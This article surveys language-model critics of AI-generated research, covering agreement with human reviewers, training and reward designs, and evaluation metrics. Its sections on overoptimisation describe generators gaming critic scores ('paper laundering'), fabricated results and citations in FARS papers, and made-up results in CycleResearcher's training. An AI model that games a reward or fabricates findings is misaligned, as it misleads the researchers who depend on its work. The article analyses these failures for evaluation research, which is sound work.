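# Language models as critics of generated research: agreement with human reviewers and what happens when a system optimises against them

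## What a research critic is asked to do, and the human judgement it is measured against

A research critic is a language model that evaluates a research idea or a scientific paper. Critics have become common because other language models now produce so much research that human readers struggle to keep up. Since 2024, several groups have built systems that propose a hypothesis, run the experiments in code and write up the result as a paper. The model or agent system whose work the critic judges is called the generator. Some critics are general-purpose models prompted with review instructions and not trained for the task. Others are trained for it by adjusting the model's weights on past reviews, ratings or experimental results.

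*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which ran for 417 hours without human intervention and wrote 166 machine-learning papers at about $1,120 each. Critics assessed the work at two stages. During the run, an evaluation agent read each research proposal and accepted it, rejected it or returned it with comments. After repeated failures, the system used the best draft it had. After the run, the team submitted the finished papers to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that reviews manuscripts. It gave 165 of the papers a mean score of 5.00 out of 10. Volunteer researchers reviewed 140 of the papers and gave a mean score of 3.23, on a scale where 6 is the threshold for acceptance.

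### Three outputs and three uses

A critic can produce a score, an accept-or-reject decision or written criticism, and these can support different conclusions. The Stanford reviewer gave FARS's papers a higher average score than the volunteers did, but its scores clustered just below 6, the line for an acceptable paper. It put only 1.8% of the papers at 6 or above, compared with 11.4% for the volunteers, though the human figure is shaky because 14 of those 16 papers had only one reviewer. Which reviewer looks stricter therefore depends on whether one compares average scores or the share of acceptable papers.

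People also use these outputs for different jobs. One is reporting how good a batch of papers is, which requires a correct scale, so a critic that scores every paper two points too high fails at it. Another is choosing among candidates, which the same error would not affect because it leaves their order unchanged. In the simplest form, best-of-n selection, the generator produces n candidates and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The result depends on how the critic orders those candidates, which may all come from one generator and resemble each other far more than conference submissions do.

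Steering is the most demanding job. In a refinement loop, the critic reviews a draft, the generator revises it, and the two repeat this for several rounds. In training, the critic's score serves as the reward, as in CycleResearcher, one of the systems surveyed in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Steering works only if the changes that raise the score also improve the research. A test on a fixed set of finished papers cannot show this, since nobody wrote those papers to raise the critic's score.

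The Stanford reviewer's results show that a critic can agree with human reviewers about as well as they agree with each other and still separate accepted papers from rejected ones poorly. Its developers, Jiang and Ng, report in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* a rank correlation of 0.42 between its score and that of one human reviewer, against 0.41 between two humans. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, ran it on 100 accepted and 100 rejected submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Human reviewers' scores averaged 6.54 for the accepted papers and 5.02 for the rejected ones, while the critic's averaged 5.59 and 5.34. The critic's gap of 0.25 points was small compared with the standard deviations within the groups, 0.59 and 0.75, so its scores for the two groups largely overlapped.

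Zhang and colleagues also read each of the critic's reviews and labelled it as an accept or a reject. By these labels, the critic accepted 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of accepted and rejected papers it classified correctly, was (76 + 48) / 2, or 62%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The team also had other reviewing agents open the code and logs behind 117 machine-written papers. Their average scores were lower than those from manuscript-only reviews for all three generators.

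### Peer review and its noise

Most tests of a critic compare it with a human reference, meaning the scores, decisions or criticisms that people gave the same work. These usually come from peer review. Three or more researchers in the field each score a submitted manuscript and describe its strengths and faults. The authors reply, the reviewers discuss, and an area chair sums up the case and recommends a decision, which the conference chairs may adjust. Much of the evidence about critics comes from ICLR because it publishes its reviews.

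NeurIPS, another of the large machine-learning conferences, has twice measured how much a paper's outcome depends on which reviewers it happens to get. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger experiment, from 2021. The organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random, duplicated them, and gave each copy its own reviewers, area chair and senior area chair. The committees did not know that a second copy existed, but the authors did, and they answered the two sets of reviews separately.

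Of the 882 papers in the analysis, the committees disagreed on 203, or 23.0%. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% if decisions had been random. Rejections were more consistent. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted only 14.9%.

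The 23% disagreement rate depends on what counts as agreement. It treats 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews as agreements, and excluding them raises the rate to 26.6%. Area chairs had also marked many decisions as ones that could go either way, and counting those as agreements lowers the rate to 16.0%. When the organisers later asked the chairs about the split decisions, they called the paper borderline in 48% of answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and conceded that the other committee was right in 7%. Some splits arose because one committee had found close prior work or an incorrect proof that the other had missed, rather than from differences in taste.

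The committees agreed least about the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for the conference's featured presentations and had three in common, which is 8% better than chance. A developer who wants a critic to pick the three best papers out of a hundred is asking for a judgement on which expert committees barely agree.

The 2014 experiment had the same basic design and a similar result. Its organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common. Because so few papers were accepted, the true overlap could be anywhere from about 38% to 62%.

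The re-analysis adds an account of where the inconsistency comes from. Cortes and Lawrence model the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

The first part, *f*ᵢ, is the quality that all reviewers of the paper see in common. The second is the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the third is the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. When the model is fitted to about 6,000 scores, these parts have variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Calibrating the scores removes the second part, and about half of the remaining variance is opinion that other reviewers do not share. In a simulation with three reviewers per paper and that degree of subjectivity, committees agreed on a little over 60% of accepted papers, which is at the upper end of the range consistent with the experiment, so differences of opinion could produce most of the inconsistency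 even if no reviewer were careless.

### How closely two reviewers agree

Correlation measures the same noise on a scale where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) computed it for ICLR 2026 in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, and Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) computed it in *Review Arcade* for ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational-linguistics conferences.

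| Source | Papers | Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | ICLR 2026, sample of 60 | two single reviewers | 0.14 |
| Baumann and colleagues | ICLR 2026, all papers | two single reviewers | 0.18 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | ACL Rolling Review, 2024–2025 | two single reviewers | 0.26 |
| Jiang and Ng | ICLR 2025, 147 papers | two single reviewers (ranks) | 0.41 |
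| Cortes and Lawrence | NeurIPS 2014, 166 papers | two committee averages, calibrated | 0.55 |
| Beygelzimer and colleagues | NeurIPS 2021, 882 papers | two committee averages | 0.58 to 0.59 |

The 0.55 sometimes appears beside the lower figures as though it measured the same thing. It does not. It compares the average of one committee with the average of another, and averaging cancels much of each reviewer's private opinion. A standard formula relates the two levels: if single reviewers correlate at *r*, averages of three correlate at 3*r* / (1 + 2*r*). Run backwards, 0.55 between committees corresponds to roughly 0.29 between single reviewers, not far above the ACL figure. Calibration contributes much less, since harshness makes up under a tenth of the variance in the 2014 scores, and the uncalibrated averages of 2021 correlate slightly better. (The same formula suggests that the half-and-half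 split flatters the reviewers. If two single calibrated scores really shared half their variance, averages of three should correlate at about 0.75.)

Baumann and colleagues also used scores given before the authors' replies and the discussion, which tend to bring reviewers closer together. Their 112,180 pairs are about as many as all the ICLR 2026 reviews would yield, so they seem to include the 21% of reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers also agree more easily when papers vary widely in quality. In the ACL data the correlation was 0.21 among accepted papers and 0.41 among rejected ones, though only 26 rejected papers had more than one review. Jiang and Ng's 0.41 is the outlier among single-reviewer figures, and chance could account for some of the difference, since their sample was 147.

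*DeepInstructor* (2026) reports that 33.9% of ICLR reviewer pairs gave a paper the same score and 19.7% differed by four points or more, on a scale with steps of two.

Noise in the human reviews limits how closely any critic can agree with them. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about research funding, where reviewers often differ systematically because they care about different aspects of a proposal. The limit is still higher than the agreement between two human reviewers. A critic that captured everything two reviewers share, without adding noise, would correlate with either of them at the square root of their correlation with each other. For Jiang and Ng's data, that is about 0.64. Their critic's correlation of 0.42 matches that of a second human reviewer but misses much of the judgement that reviewers share. The same caution applies wherever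 developers use human inconsistency as the bar, as *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) does when it compares the AI Scientist's automated reviewer with the 2021 experiment.

### Agreement, correctness and later value

A critic that agreed perfectly with reviewers might still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept papers based on how many references they contain, and so always agree without judging the research.

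A criticism or verdict is correct if it is true of the paper, and a person can sometimes check this directly. The FARS volunteers had access to each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and they flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, including fabricated results and citations to works that do not exist. A critic and a human who both read only the manuscript could agree closely and both miss these problems. How much a fault matters is harder to settle than whether it is there. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of cases and on its significance in 59.9%, though the question about significance offered three answers and the one about correctness only two.

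Later scientific value is also distinct, and researchers usually approximate it by citations. Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant relation between review score and citations seven years later (correlation 0.05, standard error 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying strong ones.

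Later studies mostly fit that conclusion. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 between human scores and citations among 1,000 highly cited accepted papers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that review scores at the ICML 2023 conference did not significantly separate more cited submissions from less cited ones, and that authors' own rankings of their papers did better. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) finds essentially no relation between ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 and a measure of how disruptive a paper later proved.

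The exception is *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), which reports a correlation of 0.57 between human scores and citations over 126 papers. It compares this with an earlier study's correlations of 0.17 within accepted papers and 0.22 within rejected papers. A high correlation is easier to get from a pool that includes both groups, and acceptance may itself bring a paper readers. The same work ranked five kinds of critic by how well they matched reviewer scores, citations and conference decisions, and got a different order for each, so which critic is best depends on the measure used.

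These distinctions matter most once a generator starts optimising for the score, which can fail in two ways. One is directionless optimisation, in which the generator iterates on a signal that does not track research quality, so the drafts keep changing without improving overall.

Overoptimisation means continuing to push up a critic's score after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. The score may have been a fair guide to quality at the start, but it stops being one as the generator exploits features other than quality that raise it.

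Hatzel and colleagues connect the second failure with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes the same weakness as a gap between quality and score that automated production can exploit. Baumann and colleagues call one way of exploiting this gap "paper laundering", which is automated rewriting that raises a critic's score without improving the scientific substance.

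The safeguard against both failures is held-out evaluation, meaning judgement by people or models that played no part in selecting, revising or training the output. The Stanford reviewer and the volunteers who read the FARS papers met that condition. The system's own evaluation agent did not, because it had already decided which proposals became papers.

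## Building a critic: prompting, training on reviews, and adding literature search

Developers building a critic must decide what the model reads, what form it fills in, how many assessments it produces and how to combine them into one verdict. If they train the model, they must also decide what counts as a good review. In 2024, developers relied on a prompt or an archive of conference reviews for most of these decisions. Since then, they have concentrated on improving training signals and giving critics access to the literature.

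### A prompted critic, step by step

The best-known prompted critic is the Automated Reviewer of the AI Scientist, a system that, like FARS, writes complete machine-learning papers. Sakana AI, which developed the system with several universities, relies on the reviewer for its claim that the papers get better as the underlying models improve. The first version of the reviewer appeared in 2024, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* describes a later one that runs on OpenAI's o4-mini model.

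The system first extracts the raw text from the manuscript's PDF, so the critic receives no figures. The prompt tells the model that it is a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and includes the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and the paper. The model then fills in a form based on the NeurIPS review form, listing strengths, weaknesses, questions, limitations and ethical concerns. It scores soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, states its confidence, and decides whether to accept or reject the paper.

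The system repeats this five times with the same model and prompt, so the reviews differ only through random sampling. The model then acts as area chair. It receives the five reviews and the guidelines, is told to be critical and cautious and to find consensus, and writes a meta-review containing the final decision. The prompt for this step does not include the paper, so the area chair cannot check the manuscript to settle a disagreement.

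The developers tested these choices one at a time, but the sample was small and most margins of error were around ten percentage points. The choice of model made a large difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the critic accepted 74% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while with GPT-4o it rejected 88% of those that ICLR had accepted. Adding a single instruction could change the results nearly as much. Telling o4-mini to accept when uncertain raised its false acceptance rate from 45% to 88%. Telling it to reject when uncertain cut that rate to 18% but raised false rejections from 15% to 41%. This made the critic stricter but hardly better at telling good papers from bad ones, as balanced accuracy only rose from 72% to 73%.

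Showing the model the figures, asking it to reconsider its review, or giving it example reviews produced no consistent gain. Using five reviews and an area chair raised balanced accuracy to 77%, but using three reviews lowered it to 66%. The margins of error are wide, so this is weak evidence for using five reviews specifically.

A critic's strictness also has to suit the venue. The AI Scientist's developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR workshop, where the standard is lower than at the main conference. With its usual prompt, the critic scored all three below the acceptance threshold. After the developers recalibrated the prompt for a workshop, it scored one above. Human reviewers also scored that paper highly enough to accept, but three papers are too few to validate a threshold.

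Errors in extracting a manuscript's text may also lead a critic to report flaws that the paper does not have. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a critic to guide the repeated revision of rejected papers, and compared two ways of feeding it a manuscript. One applied optical character recognition to the PDF. The other converted the LaTeX source with a standard tool, which broke tables and equations, and the critic then misreported numbers. A judge model rated the faithfulness of the reviews at 0.500 with character recognition and 0.365 with LaTeX conversion.

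Vats and colleagues also fix the order of the critic's work. The critic identifies the contributions and methods, searches the literature, assesses novelty and experiments, and finally checks its own factual statements. A variant that had the same tools but chose its own order often skipped steps and wrote weaker reviews. The critic keeps no memory of earlier drafts, so a previous score cannot influence the next one.

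### Training on past reviews

CycleReviewer is the main early example of a trained critic. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and more than 16,000 reviews. All the papers came from one year of one conference, so the scores followed one standard. They set aside 782 papers for testing and used 4,189 to fine-tune Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, making 12 passes over the data on eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs).

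The trained critic reads a full paper and simulates several reviewers in sequence, from the lowest rating to the highest. A simulated senior reviewer then sums up and makes a recommendation. The critic's overall score is the average of the simulated reviewers' scores.

Ordering the reviewers this way ensures a spread of opinion, which the Automated Reviewer leaves to chance. But the reviews are not independent, because the model sees the earlier ones when it writes each new one. Averaging also gives every simulated reviewer the same weight, including one that has found a fatal error. An area chair could in principle let that one objection decide the outcome, although the Automated Reviewer's instruction to find consensus discourages this.

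Weng and colleagues built CycleReviewer to supply the reward for training a generator. To save time, they had the generator make up its experimental results. CycleReviewer read only the manuscripts, so it could not check those results.

Fine-tuning appealed to developers because prompted models wrote generic, overly positive reviews and often ignored the required format. According to Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the style and structure of reviews. More data may not change this. OpenReviewer, another system in their survey, was trained on 79,000 expert reviews, but it still learned to reproduce what reviewers had written.

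*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) found two signs that training on reviews leaves gaps in a critic's abilities. Each critic reviewed the same paper three times, and the study measured how much the reviews differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference. CycleReviewer scored 0.01 and its fine-tuned successor DeepReviewer 0.02, compared with 0.20 to 0.26 for prompted critics and 0.43 for human reviewers. Some of this gap may come from a fixed template, since such measures also pick up format. According to a judge model, DeepReviewer also frequently complained of missing parameters that the paper had stated. Human reviewers often ask for missing details, and a model can learn to repeat that complaint without learning to check the paper.

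*ProReviewer* (2026) tries to teach a critic to check a paper before reviewing it. The training set draws on 4,011 ICLR 2025 submissions and their human reviews. For each review, a much larger model reconstructs steps that could have led to it. The critic learns from these reconstructions to look up parts of the paper and keep a log before it writes, and is then trained further with reinforcement learning. However, the steps are the larger model's guesses about how a reviewer worked, and they all lead to the review that the human wrote.

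### Replacing imitation with a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several reviews, a reward function scores them, and training makes reviews like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model no longer has to copy a particular human text. What it learns depends on what the reward measures, and developers usually combine several measurements because no single one captures what makes a review good.

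Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, combined nine measurements of a review into one reward. For the first eight, a classifier labels each sentence of the review by content: criticism, examples, importance and relevance, materials and methods, praise, presentation, results, and suggestions. Each kind of content adds to the reward in proportion to the share of sentences that contain it. The ninth is METEOR, a word-overlap score from machine translation, which here compares the review with the manuscript as a rough test of relevance. They first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,700 ICLR reviews that scored in the top tenth on this reward, then trained it further by reinforcement learning.

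Taechoyotin and Acuna tried weighting all nine measurements equally, and also tried weights derived from a small sample of people's votes between pairs of reviews. The vote-based weights gave METEOR 8.67 of the 9 available points and criticism 0.01. Part of METEOR's weight offsets the small scale of its scores, but it still dominated the reward. The model trained with the vote-based weights wrote long, redundant reviews that were hard to follow, and they judged the equally weighted version better.

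Both versions earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews. This shows how well training optimised the reward, but no experts compared the reviews directly. The reward credits a sentence for criticism or praise whether or not it is accurate, so it can teach a model to cover the topics of a thorough review but not to read the paper correctly.

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, rewarded the score and the text separately:

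*R* = 0.5 · *R*ᵣᵤₗₑ + 0.5 · *R*ⱼᵤ𝒹gₑ

The main part of *R*<sub>rule</sub> is exp(−(*s* − *ŝ*)² / (2*σ*²)), where *s* is the average human rating and *ŝ* is the critic's rating. It equals 1 when the two ratings match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *R*<sub>rule</sub> also subtracts a penalty for each missing section of the review and keeps the result between 0 and 1. *R*<sub>judge</sub> is 1 if a second language model prefers the critic's review to a reference review, and 0 otherwise. Many of the reference reviews are machine-written summaries of the human reviews.

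A critic can satisfy the rating half without giving useful ratings. Most papers in the training data have average ratings between 5 and 6, so a critic that always answers near the middle is seldom far off. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, their critic rated nearly every paper around 6. Giving more weight to papers with extreme ratings partly helped, but they also needed fine-tuning to get ratings across the whole scale.

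Rewarding the rating alone also did not improve the text of the reviews. A judge model scored their analytical depth at 3.99 out of 5 before reinforcement learning, 3.96 after training without the preference term, and 4.18 after training with it. This improvement reflects what language models prefer in a review, since one model supplied the reward and another measured the result. Because the reward adds the rating and preference terms, a high score on one can also make up for a low score on the other. A persuasive review with a badly wrong rating can earn 0.5, and so can a review that the judge rejects but whose rating is perfect.

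In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that imitating human reviews is the wrong goal, because reviews mix judgements of soundness with matters of taste and their points vary in quality. They broke reviews of 989 ICLR papers into about 23,000 points, 62% written by humans and the rest by a language model. Another model, GPT-5.4, then labelled each point as sound if its premises were correct, and as substantive if it raised a moderate or serious doubt about a main claim or its central evidence. Only 27% of the points were both sound and substantive, and 45% were unsound. On a sample of 226 points, GPT-5.4 agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

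Their reward combines precision, the share of the critic's points that are both sound and substantive, with recall, the share of known good points that the critic covers. It uses the F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either part is low. This prevents the trade-off in ReviewRL, and removing parts of the reward shows why each is needed:

| Reward during training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
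|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| No credit for covering known points | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| No check that points are sound | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| No check that points are substantive | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

When PaperCritic was trained without credit for coverage, its criticisms were correct more often, but it missed nearly all the known problems. When it was trained without the soundness check, it found about as many problems as before but also reported many false ones. Four other training methods, applied to the same 4-billion-parameter model, reached F1 scores between 16.6 and 23.7. GPT-5.4 was used at almost every stage, to label the data, train the soundness checker and grade the test. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as grader, PaperCritic scored 44.4 and the better of two much larger models scored 33.3, so PaperCritic's advantage is not due only to GPT-5.4's grading.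 However, the labels behind the known good points still come from GPT-5.4.

Critics can also be trained on signals from outside the review. Some critics in the survey by Wu and colleagues learn from authors' replies, assuming that useful comments are those authors accept or act on. Ryu and colleagues consider such replies too noisy. After ordinary fine-tuning on 20,861 papers and their reviews, *ReviewGuard* rewards its critic for ratings that track later citations. The critic can therefore also learn to favour things other than quality that attract citations. Developers have also trained critics on scientists' ratings of untested ideas and on the outcomes of experiments.

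### Supplying prior work

None of these rewards can give a critic knowledge of a paper it has never seen. A model's knowledge stops at some date, and it may not recall an earlier paper that makes a contribution redundant, even one published before that date. The Automated Reviewer does no literature search. ReviewRL does a limited one, in which a small model writes three questions about the manuscript, an agent answers them from the preprint server arXiv, and the critic reads the answers alongside the manuscript. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the answers, a judge model's rating of how well the reviews avoided invented claims fell from 4.62 to 4.35 out of 5.

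ScholarPeer gives search a much larger part and involves no training. Goyal and colleagues divide the work among agents that all run on Gemini 3.1 Pro:

1. A summary agent extracts the paper's claims, method and evidence.
2. A literature agent searches for related work, looks for gaps in what it has found and searches again. It accepts only preprints on arXiv and papers from leading conferences, published before the manuscript's submission date.
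3. A historian agent turns the results into a short account of how the subfield developed, as context for judging what the paper adds.
4. A "baseline scout" looks for competing methods and datasets that the authors left out of their comparisons.
5. Questioning agents probe the paper's novelty and its technical soundness. An agent with search access answers the novelty questions, and another answers the soundness questions from the paper's own methods and evidence.
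6. A final agent writes the review from the summary and the answers, following the venue's guidelines.

In a test on 200 papers, a judge model chose ScholarPeer's reviews over those of the AI Scientist's second version 85% of the time. This fell to 59% without the questioning agents, 75% without the summary, 76% without the baseline scout and 79% without the literature agent. Search alone accounted for little of the advantage, since a single Gemini 3.1 Pro prompt lost 73% of its comparisons with ScholarPeer without search and 70% with the same search tool. Much of the benefit seems to come from having the model generate specific questions and answer them before it writes the review.

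Search needs a date limit. Vats and colleagues, whose critic searches an index of more than a million papers, exclude anything published less than three months before the manuscript's submission. Without that rule, the critic faulted manuscripts for not citing work that did not yet exist. The team also checked the 17 objections about novelty or significance that remained after the last round of revision. Fourteen named specific earlier work, and all 23 of the cited papers existed and supported the objection. The sample is small and the team did the checking itself, but it found no invented references, which are a common failure of language models.

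A literature search can miss earlier versions of an idea, and *NoveltyScope* (2026) points out that any verdict on novelty depends on what the searched collection covers. Its pipeline also compares quoted passages with the stored source text, because a model can cite a real paper and misdescribe it. Searching prior work does not show whether a paper's own methods support its claims, which *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) treats as a separate task. ScholarPeer shows some of this weakness despite its questions about soundness. In the judge model's assessment, the AI Scientist's critic was occasionally better than ScholarPeer at catching internal contradictions, such as mathematically impossible probability ratios.

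### Costs and inherited mistakes

| Critic | What it learns from or needs | Reported cost | Mistake to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer | a review form and a general-purpose model | six model calls per paper | strictness that shifts with the model and the wording; no knowledge of recent work |
| CycleReviewer | 4,189 papers with their reviews | training on eight H100 GPUs | reviewers' habits, with little variation between runs |
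| REMOR | about 1,700 selected reviews and a sentence classifier | about 107 hours on two A100 GPUs, then a minute per review | criticism that fits the reward but may be false |
| ReviewRL | about 17,900 papers with ratings, after fine-tuning | 48 hours of reinforcement learning on 16 A800 GPUs | ratings drawn to the middle; the judge model's tastes |
| PaperCritic | about 21,000 labelled review points | not given | errors of the labelling model; no attention to novelty |
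| ScholarPeer | a search engine and a strong general-purpose model | about $1.20 and 10 minutes per paper | gaps in the search; weaker internal checks |

Developers can combine these routes, as ReviewRL does with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and search. Prompted critics are the easiest to update, since moving to a newer model or another venue takes only a new prompt and some recalibration, whereas a trained critic needs new data and another training run. Direct comparisons are unfair when the base models differ in age. A judge model preferred ScholarPeer to the larger CycleReviewer in 99.4% of cases, but ScholarPeer used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is far newer than CycleReviewer's base model.

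The reason to train a critic has also changed. In 2024, developers wanted to stop prompted models from praising too much. Newer models can be too critical when asked to find flaws. In the test by Ryu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, with no special training, covered 73.8% of the known serious problems, more than PaperCritic did, but only 29.3% of its points were both sound and substantive. A good prompt can now provide coverage, while training reduces false or trivial objections. In a refinement loop, each false objection can lead the generator to spend a round fixing a fault that the paper does not have.

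## Comparing the critic's scores and decisions with those of human reviewers

Developers usually validate a critic by running it on papers that people have already reviewed and measuring how closely its judgements match theirs. The result depends heavily on the measure. A critic can outscore human reviewers on one common measure without reading the papers, while a good critic can look weak on another because the reviewers disagree with each other. The published figures for the Automated Reviewer and CycleReviewer illustrate several of these problems.

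### Accept-or-reject decisions

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* compares the Automated Reviewer's decisions with ICLR's on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024. The critic accepted 45% of the papers ICLR had rejected (a false positive rate of 0.45) and rejected 17% of the papers ICLR had accepted (a false negative rate of 0.17). Its balanced accuracy is therefore (0.55 + 0.83) / 2, or 0.69, down from 0.77 in the small test used to choose this configuration. Such a drop is normal when developers pick the configuration with the best of many noisy results and then test it on more papers.

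The developers compare this with a human figure of 0.66, which they derive from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment by treating one committee's decisions as correct, scoring the other committee against them, and leaving out withdrawn papers. They found no significant difference between critic and committee (p = 0.32), but this does not show that the two are equally good, because the result is compatible with the critic being anywhere from about three points worse to nine points better.

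The critic and the human committee also make opposite kinds of mistake. The critic was lenient, while the committee was strict, with a false positive rate of 0.17 and a false negative rate of 0.52. Balanced accuracy hides this difference because it weights both errors equally, but the difference is important to anyone using the critic as a filter.

Balanced accuracy also does not measure how often an acceptance is correct, which depends on the share of good papers. ICLR had accepted about 35% of the papers in the test. Out of 1,000 such papers, the critic would accept about 290 of the 350 good ones and about 290 of the 650 others, so only half of its acceptances would be right. Generated papers may be much weaker. If 5% of them deserved acceptance, the critic would accept about 42 of the 50 good papers in every 1,000 and about 428 of the 950 others, so only 9% of its acceptances would be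 right.

The developers put more weight on F1, on which the critic scored 0.62 and the human committee 0.49, a highly significant difference. F1 combines precision, the share of acceptances that are right, with recall, the share of good papers that the critic accepts. F1 depends on the acceptance rate because precision does. The NeurIPS committees accepted about 27% of the papers in their sample, compared with 35% in the ICLR set. The table below keeps each reviewer's error rates fixed and varies only the share of good papers.

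| Papers that deserve acceptance | Critic's acceptances that are right | Critic's F1 | Committee's acceptances that are right | Committee's F1 | F1 from accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 0.16 | 13% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 27% (NeurIPS sample) | 41% | 0.54 | 51% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 35% (ICLR 2017–2024) | 50% | 0.62 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.73 | 74% | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The critic's lead over the committee shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05 at the committee's acceptance rate, and at 5% the committee is ahead. A critic that accepted every paper in the ICLR set would score 0.52, also above the committee's published 0.49.

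The critic's results on papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training, show the same effect. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.66, but F1 rose from 0.62 to 0.67, because ICLR accepted about 44% of the papers in that set. The developers acknowledge that the human and machine figures come from different pools of papers, and that this could explain the critic's higher F1.

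AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. It is unaffected when all scores are too high by the same amount, so it is better for evaluating a critic that ranks papers than one that accepts or rejects them. It also averages over all pairs of accepted and rejected papers, whereas best-of-*n* selection depends mostly on the order of the highest-ranked papers.

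The AUCs published for the Automated Reviewer, 0.69 and 0.65, probably don't measure how well it ranks papers. An AUC calculated from yes-or-no decisions equals balanced accuracy. The human figure of 0.65 must have been calculated this way, since it comes from the committees' decisions alone. The critic's figures probably were too, since they match its balanced accuracy almost exactly.

### Why a constant guess can beat a human reviewer

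Weng and colleagues reported, as their main result, that CycleReviewer's scores had a mean absolute error 26.89% lower than those of individual human reviewers. Mean absolute error is the average distance between a reviewer's scores and reference scores. Because nobody knows a paper's true score, they set one human reviewer's score aside, used the average of the others as the reference, and measured both CycleReviewer and the reviewer they had set aside against it.

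This comparison favours any critic that avoids extreme scores. Suppose that the true quality of papers varies with a standard deviation of 1, that each reviewer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, and that each paper has four reviewers. The reference is the average of three reviewers, so its noise has a variance of 1.5² / 3, or 0.75. The expected squared errors are then:

- for the fourth reviewer, 1.5² + 0.75 = 3.0;
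- for a critic that gives every paper the average score, 1² + 0.75 = 1.75;
- for a critic that knows each paper's true quality, 0.75.

Guessing the same score for every paper gives a squared error 42% lower than the human reviewer's. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the absolute error is 24% lower. But a constant guess does not distinguish good papers from bad ones, while the reviewer's scores would correlate with true quality at about 0.55.

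Weng and colleagues correctly point out that noise in the reference adds the same amount to both errors and so cancels when one compares them. But this does not solve the problem, because without the 0.75 added by noise, the constant guess still has an error of 1.0 and the reviewer 2.25. The constant is closer to the truth on average because squared error penalises a reviewer's private opinion more than it rewards the information in the score.

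In this model, a constant guess has a lower error than a human reviewer whenever the noise has a larger variance than true quality, or equivalently, whenever two reviewers correlate at less than 0.5. The correlations between single reviewers reported earlier were all lower than that, from 0.14 to 0.41. Beating a human reviewer's error is therefore very easy at these conferences. A fair test also reports the error of a constant guess, as Hatzel and colleagues do in *Review Arcade*. Averaging the scores of a panel of critics can lower the error in the same way, by pulling scores towards the middle.

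CycleReviewer's improvement over the human reviewer is about the size that giving every paper the same score could produce. Its mean absolute error was 0.92, compared with 1.16 for the human reviewer, and its mean squared error was 1.43, compared with 2.34. These figures imply reductions of 21% and 39%, smaller than the 26.89% and 48.77% stated in the paper's text. Weng and colleagues do not report the error of a constant score, but it can be estimated from the human error. If each paper had three or four reviewers whose scores correlate at between 0.18 and 0.41, a constant score would have a mean squared error between about 1.0 and 1.9, and CycleReviewer's 1.43 is in the middle of that range.

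The critic's error also fell from 1.43 to 1.25 when the reference included all the reviewers. Its scores were the same in both cases, but averaging over one more reviewer made the reference less noisy. Errors from studies with different numbers of reviewers are therefore not comparable.

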